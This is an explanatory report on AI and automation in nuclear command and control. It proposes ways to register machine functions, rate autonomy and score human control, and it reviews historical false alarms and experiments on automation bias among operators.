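# Regular assessment of autonomy in nuclear weapons systems and of human control over them

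## Nuclear command systems and the meaning of human control

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces: managing them, planning for their use, monitoring the situation, deciding and directing. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and each needs people, rules and machines to connect the leaders who may order a strike with the crews who would carry it out. Parts of that chain have been automated since the 1950s. Militaries are now bringing artificial intelligence into the systems around it, and some of their governments have promised that people will keep control of any decision to use a nuclear weapon. Regular assessment would test that promise. Every year or two, assessors would use the same methods to examine the same systems and the people who run them, looking for signs that human control was weakening.

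Most of the public detail about nuclear command systems is American. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), by the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan, takes five functions of nuclear command and control from US doctrine. Force management means assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces. Planning means writing and revising the plans for using them. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making covers the review and consultation that go into an order, and force direction means carrying out the order, including an order to stop or to disable weapons. A machine can take over much of the monitoring and planning without being given a decision to make. But leaders base their decisions on the information from monitoring and choose among the plans they have,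 so anything that shapes this work also shapes their decisions.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the equipment, software, procedures and people through which leaders exercise this authority. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate of more than 200 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Most also serve conventional operations. Conventional sensors, intelligence databases and planning tools outside NC3 can still alter what a president hears in a crisis. The useful category for an assessment is therefore the nuclear-relevant system, meaning any system whose output can affect a nuclear decision, whether or not it belongs to NC3.

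### One warning, from satellite to launch crew

American planners require that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use, and that nobody ever be able to use them without that order. *On the Precipice* (2026), Peter Hays's study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the official names for these requirements as positive control and negative control, respectively, and their common name as the "always/never rule". The requirements conflict because an extra check slows down a genuine order, while a shortcut that speeds it up leaves fewer chances to stop an error.

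Hays describes how the system would respond to a hypothetical large Russian attack. Infrared satellites would probably detect the heat of the rising missiles first. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and England, which cover the shortest flight paths over the polar regions, would then supply a second, independent indication. The system requires different kinds of sensor to agree because any one kind can be wrong. Software also has to separate real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and false signals that an intruder might have planted.

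Officers then convene a series of conferences over secure lines. The first assesses the warning data (a false alarm from a training tape in 1979 went no further than this stage). If the evidence grows stronger, the president, the secretary of defense and the senior commanders discuss the response in a missile attack conference. An intercontinental missile may allow 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and a missile from a nearby submarine only a few. Detection and conferencing use up part of that time. The rest is the decision window, which runs from when information reaches a responsible person to the last moment that person's decision can take effect. Its length depends partly on policy, and the United States deliberately does not publish whether it would retaliate on warning, after the first detonations or after the attack had ended.

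The US president alone can order nuclear use. A military aide carries a briefcase with the war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and picks a prepared option or one planners have adapted to the crisis. The Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, turn the order into a short encrypted message and send it by several routes at once, including very low frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold. Two people must confirm it and act together, and no single person has enough information to arm a weapon. Most American weapons also have electronic locks, which Hays describes as deliberately slow, to leave time for a last human check. A ballistic missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be recalled after launch, so any check must come before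 then.

People are involved at every step of this chain. But having a person at the end of it guarantees less control than it seems to, because the president and the crews act on information that machines and other people have already filtered. Few of them have the time or the means to work from the raw data themselves.

### Automation and AI in 2026

Some of that filtering is decades old. The SAGE air defence network, which the United States began in the early 1950s, used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. The first missile warning radars filtered their own cluttered returns, and by the 1970s satellites automatically recognised missile plumes by their infrared signature. Nobody disputes that this kind of automation is in service. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, calls the present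 early-warning systems semi-automated and treats AI as a possible way to improve how they process, verify and present information.

It is harder to establish whether newer AI is already part of NC3, and two informed accounts from 2025 differ. Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, though he thought it almost certain that AI would enter neighbouring systems. Saltini and colleagues judged it "highly likely" that integration of cutting-edge AI was under way. They cite a statement from Strategic Command that AI would be central to modernising NC3, and agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic had their models tested in the American nuclear weapons complex. But the statement describes a plan, and the agreements cover research and evaluation, not use in warning centres or by launch crews. The public evidence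 therefore supports Shanahan's narrower reading, though much of the information that would settle the question is secret.

Some AI systems relevant to NC3 are experimental rather than fielded. Hays reports that the US Missile Defense Agency has tried AI algorithms to distinguish missile trajectories from clutter, and that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA is developing software agents to defend critical networks against cyberattack. The Air Force is building a network that uses AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it, but has not formally brought it into nuclear operations. Writers on NC3 also discuss the possibility of tools that would model an adversary's reactions during a crisis or reorder target lists as warning data came in, but no public source reports that these tools are in service.

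Official statements tend to blur these stages. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that a human would stay "in the loop". Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has since listed NC3 modernisation and the integration of AI together as current work, but this does not show that the AI is part of NC3.

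Military use of AI is much clearer outside NC3, where it is real and growing quickly. Since 2017 the Pentagon's Project Maven has applied AI to surveillance data. By the department's count, reported in TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, its own generative AI service, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.3 million users within five months. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, from September 2026, Shanahan argued that the gravest risks may come less from giving AI authority over weapons than from AI speeding up decisions and shaping what commanders believe to be true. If he is right, an assessment that looked only at launch authority would miss those risks.

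Much less is public about Russia and China. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast network from the Cold War under a single decision-maker. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to a lower-level officer if an attack cut off the leadership, as Schwartz and Horowitz explain in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). China has a simpler system with less old hardware to replace, so Saltini and colleagues expect new technology to be quicker to install there. According to The Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both China and the United States are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. Those signs do not show exactly what either country has in service.

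### What governments have promised

An assessment needs something to check against, and three texts offer it. Each covers a different stretch of the chain from sensor to crew.

Britain, France and the United States made the broadest commitment in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and analysis on which a leader relies. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. He adds that a draft of the US State Department's political declaration on military AI had similar wording, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

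In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words that War on the Rocks quotes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). This is non-binding, and it is also narrower, since it covers the decision and leaves out the information behind it. (The US-China arrangements of 2026 on AI have added no means of verification.)

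*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual US defence act, made it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It listed three ways AI might do so: through the functioning of weapons, through the validation of messages from command authorities, and through damage to "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The natural reading of a positive human action is something a person must do before the order can go forward, so a failure to object would not count. But Congress did not define the phrase, and it applied the principle to the execution of a presidential decision, which comes after the president has decided. The section also welcomed the considered use of AI earlier in the process, to strengthen the security of early-warning networks and to make planning more efficient.

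An AI tool could misread sensor data, and a president who believed the result could order a strike that two officers then carried out according to procedure. This would satisfy the 2024 wording, because a person made the decision, and the requirement of positive human actions, because people executed it. Only the British, French and American promise clearly covers this failure, and even then someone would have to show that humans had been too little involved in "informing" the president.

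None of the three commitments provides a way to judge when human control is too thin. Section 1638 contains no test, deadline or duty to report, and it is worded in terms of what "should" happen. The 2022 pledge has no scale for measuring human involvement, and Biden and Xi left "control" undefined. According to The Straits Times, Tianjiao Jiang, a security scholar at Fudan University, wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" because otherwise both could use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards. Cotton's phrase "in the loop" is also too vague, since it covers both an officer with ten minutes and the raw data and one with eight seconds and a green button.

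### Capability, delegated authority and practice

Much of the vagueness comes from failing to distinguish capability, delegated authority and practice. Capability is what a machine could do without a person if it were allowed to. Engineers change it, sometimes with a routine software update. Delegated authority is what the rules and the design of the system permit the machine to do without a person's approval. Commanders or designers change it, and the change is usually recorded in a document or a setting. Practice is what people in fact leave to the machine, whatever the rules say, and it can change without anyone deciding to change it.

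In a hypothetical warning centre, a rule requires officers to examine the sensor data behind every track that the software labels a missile before confirming the label. In the first year, officers open the data for 95% of these tracks. By the fifth year, they open it for 30% and confirm the rest on the label alone, because the software is nearly always right, shifts are long, and new officers learn the job from colleagues who have come to trust the software. The software and the rule have not changed, and an auditor who checks only whether an officer pressed "confirm" would find perfect compliance in both years.

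A possible real instance comes from just outside nuclear command. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) says that an intelligence report that spring wrongly placed components of a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship. According to *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* (Hindustan Times), the analyst had asked a chatbot to interpret reporting on the ship's manifest, then used AI again to put the answer into the standard format. Aircraft were already in the air. TechRadar adds that officials looked at the underlying information shortly before the planned boarding and found the error. The story rests on unnamed sources, the Pentagon has not commented, and nobody has reported whether any rule on checking had changed beforehand. It is also mixed evidence, because people did catch the mistake, though very late.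 Still, humans made every formal decision, and the error arose in a step that an analyst had left to a machine.

Human control, in the sense an assessment needs, is the ability of responsible people to understand a system's output, weigh it in the time available, and refuse or override it. Erosion of human control is a lasting decline in that ability, whether or not any rule has changed. A change in practice does not by itself prove such a decline, since the officers in the invented warning centre might skip most checks and still spot a bad label when it mattered. But there is reason to expect that habitually skipping checks will eventually weaken the ability. In *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of non-nuclear command systems for the British Foreign Office, RAND warns that over-reliance on automated tools may reduce professional judgement,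 and that staff must keep the skill to challenge what a machine produces. An assessment would need to measure how far this holds for nuclear crews.

No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to run a full assessment of this kind, but its outline is simple. Assessors first record, for each nuclear-relevant system, what the machine could do, what it has permission to do and what people leave to it. They then measure human control, for example by recording how long people have to decide and how often crews reject false warnings inserted into drills. They compare the results with a baseline, a fixed earlier measurement, because a slow decline can look harmless when each year is compared only with the year before. If they find a real and lasting decline, someone with the authority to act restores a check, retrains the crews or takes the software out of service. The assessors then measure again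 to see whether control has recovered.

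## Recording what machines do and scoring human control

An assessment of human control starts with a list of the functions that machines perform. A function is one task in which software takes in information and passes on a result, such as joining radar returns into a track or ranking possible targets. Listing functions is more useful than listing computers because one computer may perform dozens of functions for different people, and a routine update can add another without anyone installing new equipment. A list of computers would miss that addition.

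### What goes into the register

No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to keep such a register, so this design is a proposal, though parts of it have precedents. For each function, assessors would record the machine's task, the person who can refuse its output, the fallback, the software version, the data sources and every change since the baseline.

The entry for the task has to separate what the software is able to do from what it is permitted to do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, advise anyone putting AI into a high-stakes setting to examine the setting, the software's "affordances" (the connections and tools through which it can affect the world) and its permissions to use them. They concentrate on these because researchers still understand little about how an AI system's own capabilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control,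 whereas an operator can look up its permissions. Suppose a warning tool is permitted only to display its results, but runs on a network that could carry an alert to every command post. It has the affordance to send alerts but not the permission, and an entry reading "displays results" would not show that changing one setting would let it send them.

The entry for the person names a post and states what happens if its holder does nothing. The fallback is how the crew works if they switch the software off or stop trusting it. The security scholar Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that an AI application is less risky if people can carry on competently without it. The register should therefore give the date when a crew last used the fallback, since one that nobody has used for five years may not work in practice.

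*Before the IC Trusts AI*, a Cipher Brief article on intelligence agencies, recommends recording both the provenance of data (where it came from) and its lineage (what happened to it on the way, who checked it and who can alter it). In missile warning, it also matters whether the person who can refuse has any information that did not pass through the same software. The false alarm of 1979 came from a training tape. A realistic tape contains all the sensor readings that a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have judged the attack real. Only someone who could look beyond the sensor data could recognise the mistake. Assessors can find this weakness without running a drill, by checking whether everything on an officer's desk comes from the software that the officer has to check.

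Version numbers let assessors match a result to the software that produced it. The change log should cover more than code, because new wording on a display, a shorter deadline or fewer staff on a shift can each alter what people leave to the machine. Without this log, assessors who found a decline in human control could not tell which changes had preceded it.

### Conventional sensors and planning tools

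A register limited to NC3 would be much shorter, but it would leave out many of the places where an error could start. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) quotes a former senior US Air Force officer as saying that nuclear operations need "seamless integration of conventional and nuclear forces". The Pentagon's plan for linking its conventional command networks includes integration with NC3 "where appropriate". Under the same plan, commanders are to get AI software that analyzes battlefield data and proposes actions. In a conventional crisis, such software might use incomplete data and propose a strike on a communications post that the enemy also uses for its nuclear forces.

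*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. The data was previously held in separate systems, and combining it lets operators assess threats faster. But an error in a commercial feed, or in the software that merges the feeds, can reach people who may have to judge whether a nuclear attack has begun.

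Some functions outside NC3 belong in the register because they can raise nuclear risk by affecting another state's nuclear decisions. Lin imagines an AI authorized to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that track targets for conventional weapons. If those satellites also served the other side's nuclear forces, its leaders could mistake the loss for the start of a much worse attack.

The register could grow too large for anyone to keep current. Lin points out that AI can be used anywhere a computer can, including for auto-complete in a word processor, which he considers entirely uncontroversial. A workable rule might be to write a full entry only where a wrong output could reach a nuclear decision before anyone checked it independently, and a single line for everything else. Even then, assessors could not rely on the list of approved software and would have to ask people what they actually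 use. In the reported case of the Chinese ship, the error came from what sounds like office work. The Cipher Brief advises treating unapproved AI as more than a discipline problem, since it usually means that the organisation has not supplied secure tools quickly enough.

### The American inventory of 2024

The United States briefly required something similar. The Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (October 2024) required agencies to inventory their "high-impact" AI uses each year and send the inventory to the president's national security adviser. Each entry had to describe the use, its purpose and expected benefits, its risks, and how the agency was managing them. The rules applied to the functions that relied on AI, not to the whole information system around them, and a register should use the same unit. The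 Framework separately prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.

Neither provision appears to be in force today. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". It does not name the Framework, but the Framework's opening lines say that it fulfills a section of the 2024 memorandum, now known as NSM-25, so "associated guidance" very likely includes it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explained the repeal by describing the old memorandum as outdated and a burden on AI adoption.

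The published text of the new memorandum contains no nuclear clause and no duty to keep an inventory, though either could return in the policy or the classified annex that the memorandum ordered. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy on governing AI in these systems, with reporting requirements. The annex was due within the same period. Public sources do not make clear whether the new policy came out. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* reports that a second presidential memorandum, signed about a week after the first, ordered the committee's re-establishment.

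The Framework lasted less than twenty months, but other American commitments survive, including section 1638 of the defence act. General Cotton also promised in 2025, as quoted by Mishra and Reiner, to keep a human in the loop for both informing and executing the president's decisions. But a commander's statement is easy to change. Depp and Scharre argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that the principle should go into law so that a later administration could not drop it without Congress.

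Even if it were still in force, the inventory would have been a limited baseline, because agencies did not have to record the fallback, the software version or the changes since the previous year. A use counted as high-impact if its output was "a principal basis" for a risky decision, so an agency could have left out software that filtered one of several inputs. The Framework was stronger on day-to-day practice, requiring agencies to train people against over-reliance on AI, seek independent evaluation where practicable and hold periodic human reviews. Those duties also seem to have ended, unless the new policy restores them.

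### Levels of autonomy

Once assessors have a register, they can rate how much of each function the machine performs. The best-known scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, has ten levels. At level 1 a person does the whole job, and at level 2 the computer helps by setting out the options. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if a person approves. At level 6 it tells the person what it is about to do, in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 upwards it acts before telling the person, and by level 10 it also decides whether to tell anyone.

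The step from level 5 to level 6 is especially important in nuclear command because an officer who fails to respond, whether distracted, confused or dead, blocks the action at level 5 but lets it proceed at level 6. If "positive human actions" in section 1638 means what it seems to mean, level 6 would be unacceptable for executing a president's order.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage gets its own level, so a system has a profile instead of a single number. An invented system that gathers and interprets sensor data almost unaided, but leaves people to choose and act, might have a profile of 8, 8, 2, 2. Another that relies on people to gather and interpret the data, but chooses and acts almost unaided, might have a profile of 2, 2, 8, 8. Both average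 5, but neither fits level 5 on the original scale, where a computer acts only with a person's approval.

A single number would still mislead if it recorded only the highest level of automation or the level at the final stage. The highest level would make almost any modern warning system look alarming, since satellites have detected missile plumes automatically for decades, while the final level would make almost any system look safe. Lin describes a chain that runs from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the national leader, with no people involved along the way. The leader still decides, but only from what the machine has supplied. A profile of this chain would show high automation in the first two stages and in much of the third.

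*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, proposes five levels of autonomy: assistive, advisory, supervisory, conditional and high. Unlike the older scales, it also describes how the machine affects the person. At the advisory level, the machine's ranking of options starts to shape a commander's view before deliberation. At the supervisory level, people think less deeply about the task and slip into passive monitoring. At the conditional level, they defer to the system because it seems reliable. The essay also names the kind of engagement people would need at each level, such as questioning the software's assumptions at the advisory level or enforced review cycles at the supervisory level.

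These effects are worth looking for, but the essay gives no measurements to show that they appear at those levels. It also ties each effect to a level, so an assessor who rated a system "supervisory" and therefore wrote down "passive monitoring" would be recording a prediction as a finding. A large system could easily be advisory in planning and conditional in air defence at the same time. Annett and Giordano themselves give a reason to measure human engagement separately, writing that risk rises when it weakens, not simply because autonomy increases.

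Operators can have much less control over a weapon than its formal level suggests. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft. Depp and Scharre note that humans were in the loop both times. However, the operators did not fully understand the automation and were not effectively in control of it.

### Scoring the person's control

Assessors should therefore give human control its own score for each function, and tie each score to a named post. The scale below is an invented example that no military or researcher has validated. It turns the definition of human control into four aspects, with practised skill added because people can lose an ability they never use.

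| Aspect | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Sees only the conclusion | Sees the conclusion and the software's stated reasons | Can open the underlying data | Can also check a source that the software does not handle |
| Time | No check fits into the time available | One quick check fits | The full prescribed check fits | The full check and a discussion with colleagues fit |
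| Power to refuse | Cannot stop the output | Can object, but the output goes forward meanwhile | Can stop it with someone else's agreement | The output waits for this person's approval |
| Practised skill | Has never practised refusing | Practised in initial training only | Practised in the past year | Practised in the past year and caught most injected false warnings |

Suppose that the duty officers in a warning centre score 3 for understanding, 1 for time, 3 for power to refuse and 2 for practised skill. Their commander then adds drills, and the score for skill rises to 3. The commander also wants the first warning conference to start sooner, so officers now have 20 seconds to approve or reject each label. Opening the sensor data takes 40 seconds, so the score for time falls to 0. The score for power to refuse stays at 3 because nothing goes forward without the officers' approval.

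The scores have gone from 3, 1, 3, 2 to 3, 0, 3, 3. Both sets have a mean of 2.25, so a report that gave only the mean would show no change. Yet the officers can no longer check anything, because they have only 20 seconds. Their understanding of the system, their full authority to refuse its output and their good training don't help them in that time.

Averaging the scores would wrongly let strength in one aspect of control make up for weakness in another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a theoretical paper by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues from July 2026, argues that staying in control requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and that control can fail through any part of it. It also counts the time available to react as part of the capacity a controller needs. The paper is about control in general and includes no tests on military crews, but its reasoning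 applies directly to them, since an officer who cannot finish the check in time gains nothing from being better at it.

Other ways of combining the scores have problems too. Multiplying them would reveal the fall to 0 in the example, but the product can rise even when the lowest score falls, since scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 give 16 while 3, 1, 3, 2 give 18. Lin, who lists six conditions that make a use of AI in the nuclear enterprise less risky, says that they cannot be reduced to a single measure and suggests counting how many an application meets. This is sensible for screening proposals, but as a measure of control it would have the same flaw as the mean, because an application could meet the other five conditions without giving people adequate time to review the output.

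Assessors must therefore report the lowest score and the aspect it belongs to. They should print the other three scores beside it, since 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3, 1, 3, 3 have the same lowest score but need very different repairs. They should not add up scores across functions either, because ten well-supervised maintenance tools do not make up for one warning display that nobody has time to check. A single assessor's misjudgement can change the lowest score, so two assessors should score each function separately before comparing notes.

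### Perimeter and a warning aid

The Soviet Perimeter system is a hard case for any such scheme. Depp and Scharre write that the system, which dates from the 1980s, reportedly uses a network of sensors to look for signs of a nuclear attack while it is activated. In their account, if the sensors find such signs, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If no signal comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty. The system's nickname, "dead hand", suggests instead that it launches missiles by itself, and some popular accounts describe it that way.

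On this account, giving the system a single level of autonomy would be badly misleading. The machine acquires and analyses the information. Unless commanders signal, it then transfers the authority to launch, which resembles level 6. But a person still has to decide whether to launch. Someone who rated only that last step could truthfully report a human in the loop, but would miss that silence from the top is enough to change who may start a nuclear war.

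The control scores depend on whose control is being assessed. Depp and Scharre explain that Perimeter was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of pressure to decide in haste, since they could wait for better information knowing that retaliation was assured. The system may therefore have raised the leaders' score for time. For the junior officer, it is uncertain what the sensors are, what the officer can see of their data, how long the officer has, and whether declining to launch is a real option. Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that it had been "improved", but neither remark shows how it works now. An honest assessor outside Russia would enter "unknown" for all four of the officer's scores, because even a cautious 1 or 2 would present a guess as a measurement.

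An AI warning aid is easier to score, and it shows what the register adds to the scores. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm trained to detect signs that a crew is fuelling a missile. Its display could read "fueling", which is what it has detected, or "preparing to launch", which is a conclusion that may be wrong. An analyst who reads "fueling" might look for more information. If an update changed the first wording to the second, the sensors, the algorithm and its accuracy would stay the same, but the software would now make an inference that used to belong to the analyst. This inference is a poor one to hand over if, as Lin warns, judgements about intent have no clear ground truth to test them against.

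The illustrative scale would not reflect this update at first, because analysts could still open the images and the score for understanding would stay at 2. The log of changes would show the update if someone had thought to record a change of wording. Assessors would then know to check whether the analysts had stopped opening the images.

### When automation strengthens control

Lin argues, as do Depp and Scharre, that more automation is sometimes better, and they have good reasons. One of the principles in Lin's article is that AI could enhance human control over nuclear weapons. The US military continuously evaluates people with access to nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, from financial trouble to drug use, and an AI could sort through all this information and flag cases for a person to review. AI is also good at recognising patterns, such as a person's gait, which could help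 keep unauthorised people away from the weapons. Depp and Scharre expect that good use of AI could improve early warning and make it harder to destroy a country's forces in a first strike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* adds that faster processing of satellite and radar data could give decision-makers more time.

Most of these benefits are predictions, but the best-known case of a person overruling a machine also supports the argument. In 1983 a Soviet warning system signalled that several American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack would involve more missiles. Depp and Scharre mention that he also relied on the early-warning radars, which had not picked anything up. Those radars were independent of the system that raised the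 alarm, and they helped him to reject its warning. Removing them would have made the warning system less automated, but it would also have weakened Petrov's control.

An extra machine helps only against errors it does not share with the first. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should run two AI systems, trained on different data and using different algorithms, much as it now requires two kinds of sensor to agree. This could protect against a fault in either algorithm. It would not have helped in 1979, because the false data would have reached both systems and looked real to both.

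Assessors should keep the autonomy profile and the control scores in separate columns, because a higher autonomy score is not in itself a worse result. When autonomy rises, they should score human control again. Officers' control may improve even as the machine does more, if the new software shows them an independent source and leaves them enough time to use it. A control score also does not translate directly into a level of nuclear risk. Lin gives the example of a country that plans to launch vulnerable land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. A false warning is far more dangerous there than in a country without such missiles, even if the software and the officers are identical.

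For some functions, a score of 0 is intended. The electronic lock on a weapon gives its crew no power to refuse, because they cannot arm the weapon without the code. Planners took that control from the crew so that the president would keep it. The register should therefore also record whether each function, when it fails, tends to prevent the use of weapons or encourage it. A faulty lock may block a genuine order, which is serious, but a faulty warning label pushes people towards using the weapons, and a person who can refuse matters most in that case.

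## Testing whether operators still judge for themselves

An officer may have the time, data and authority to reject a false warning and still confirm it. Assessors have to test for this by giving crews some false warnings and counting how many they reject, because they cannot discover it from the rules or the workstation's design.

### How reliance grows while the rules stay the same

If software labels 1,000 tracks a month and gets one wrong, an officer who spends a minute checking each label will work almost 17 hours to find a single error, which may well be harmless. Skipping a check rarely has visible consequences, and officers who have stopped checking no longer see the errors that might have persuaded them to start again.

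Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separates the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the machine gave no alert. It also cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software can therefore make officers worse at catching the errors that remain. The software may still be worth using overall. If its errors fall from 100 to 10 and the share that officers catch falls from 80% to 40%, only 6 errors get through instead of 20. But the remaining errors are likely to come from unusual situations, such as a nuclear crisis.

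Officers can also lose the skill to judge for themselves. An officer who no longer opens the sensor data gets out of practice at reading it, and after some years might not recognise a false track even with the data on the screen. Officers who arrived after the software may never have learned to read the data. Attention is another problem. Depp and Scharre think it unrealistic to expect someone who has passively watched a machine for hours to notice a fault suddenly and take over correctly. They cite the crashes of an Air France airliner in 2009 and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 as evidence that much depends on how crews and automation interact.

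In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the batteries' software mistook the aircraft for enemy missiles. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated decision aid made an error and the units followed their established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. This is a clear military case of supervision in name only, because operators had the authority to stop the engagement but their routine had not prepared them to doubt the software's identification. Peacetime drills in which the software mislabelled a friendly aircraft might have exposed this weakness before the war.

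Operators can also make mistakes by rejecting a machine's correct judgement. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. A test that rewarded crews for overruling the machine would encourage this error, so assessors have to include warnings that crews should confirm.

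### Grounds for doubt in 1979 and 1983

Stanislav Petrov correctly rejected the Soviet missile warning of 1983 for two reasons. Ground radars, which were separate from the system that raised the alarm, had detected nothing, and the warning showed only a few missiles, when what he knew about how states fight led him to expect many more in a real attack. Neither reason was conclusive. Ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so the lack of a detection meant little in the first minutes, and an attack meant only to kill the Soviet leadership might have used few missiles.

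During the false alarm of 9 November 1979, American officers could check the warning against the sensors' own readings. Screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack, and fighters took off. Staff then contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none of them was tracking an attack. The alarm came from exercise data that had entered the computers downstream of the sensors, so the stations' readings were still reliable.

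Every false warning in a drill needs at least one reason for doubt that is independent of the faulty part of the system and that a competent crew could find in the time available. It might be a radar that shows no attack, or a pattern of attack that no planner would choose. Without such a reason, the crew can only guess, and the result doesn't measure their judgement.

Assessors should also record the crew's grounds for its judgment, because a software change can remove them. If an update merged satellite and radar data into a single figure for the likelihood of attack, an officer in Petrov's position could no longer see that the two sources disagreed, and would be left with only a general sense of what a real attack should look like.

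### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people follow advice from an AI on a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, and asked them to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, which was partly hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

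As people's background in AI (their knowledge, familiarity and experience) increased, their predicted rate of switching after advice from an AI rose from 20% to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little. But switching is not always a mistake, since the advice could be right. Many participants also had little judgement of their own to give up, as they had identified only 2.65 out of 5 aircraft on average in the practice rounds, hardly better than chance.

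For this reason the percentages tell us almost nothing about a trained warning crew. A different result from the same experiment seems more likely to carry over. People who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time. If skill protects people from following a machine too readily, a crew whose skill has faded will also become more dependent, and the two processes will feed each other. (The experiment did not assign people to skill levels at random, so this is a correlation.)

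Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the visible features. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), and the civilians in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for differences in practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex.

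This is the best recent evidence on people entering the military, and it is moderately encouraging. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain the gap between cadets and civilians, but they accept that they cannot prove it. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier, and the adjustment may not capture all the ways cadets differ from other young people.

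A second finding is more worrying for nuclear command. Cadets switched their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, against 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take the greater reliance on the tested adviser as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in ordinary life it's sensible to rely more on a tested tool. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Any AI tool in a nuclear warning centre would come with the strongest assurances its makers could give, so crews might be most inclined to believe it where an error would be worst.

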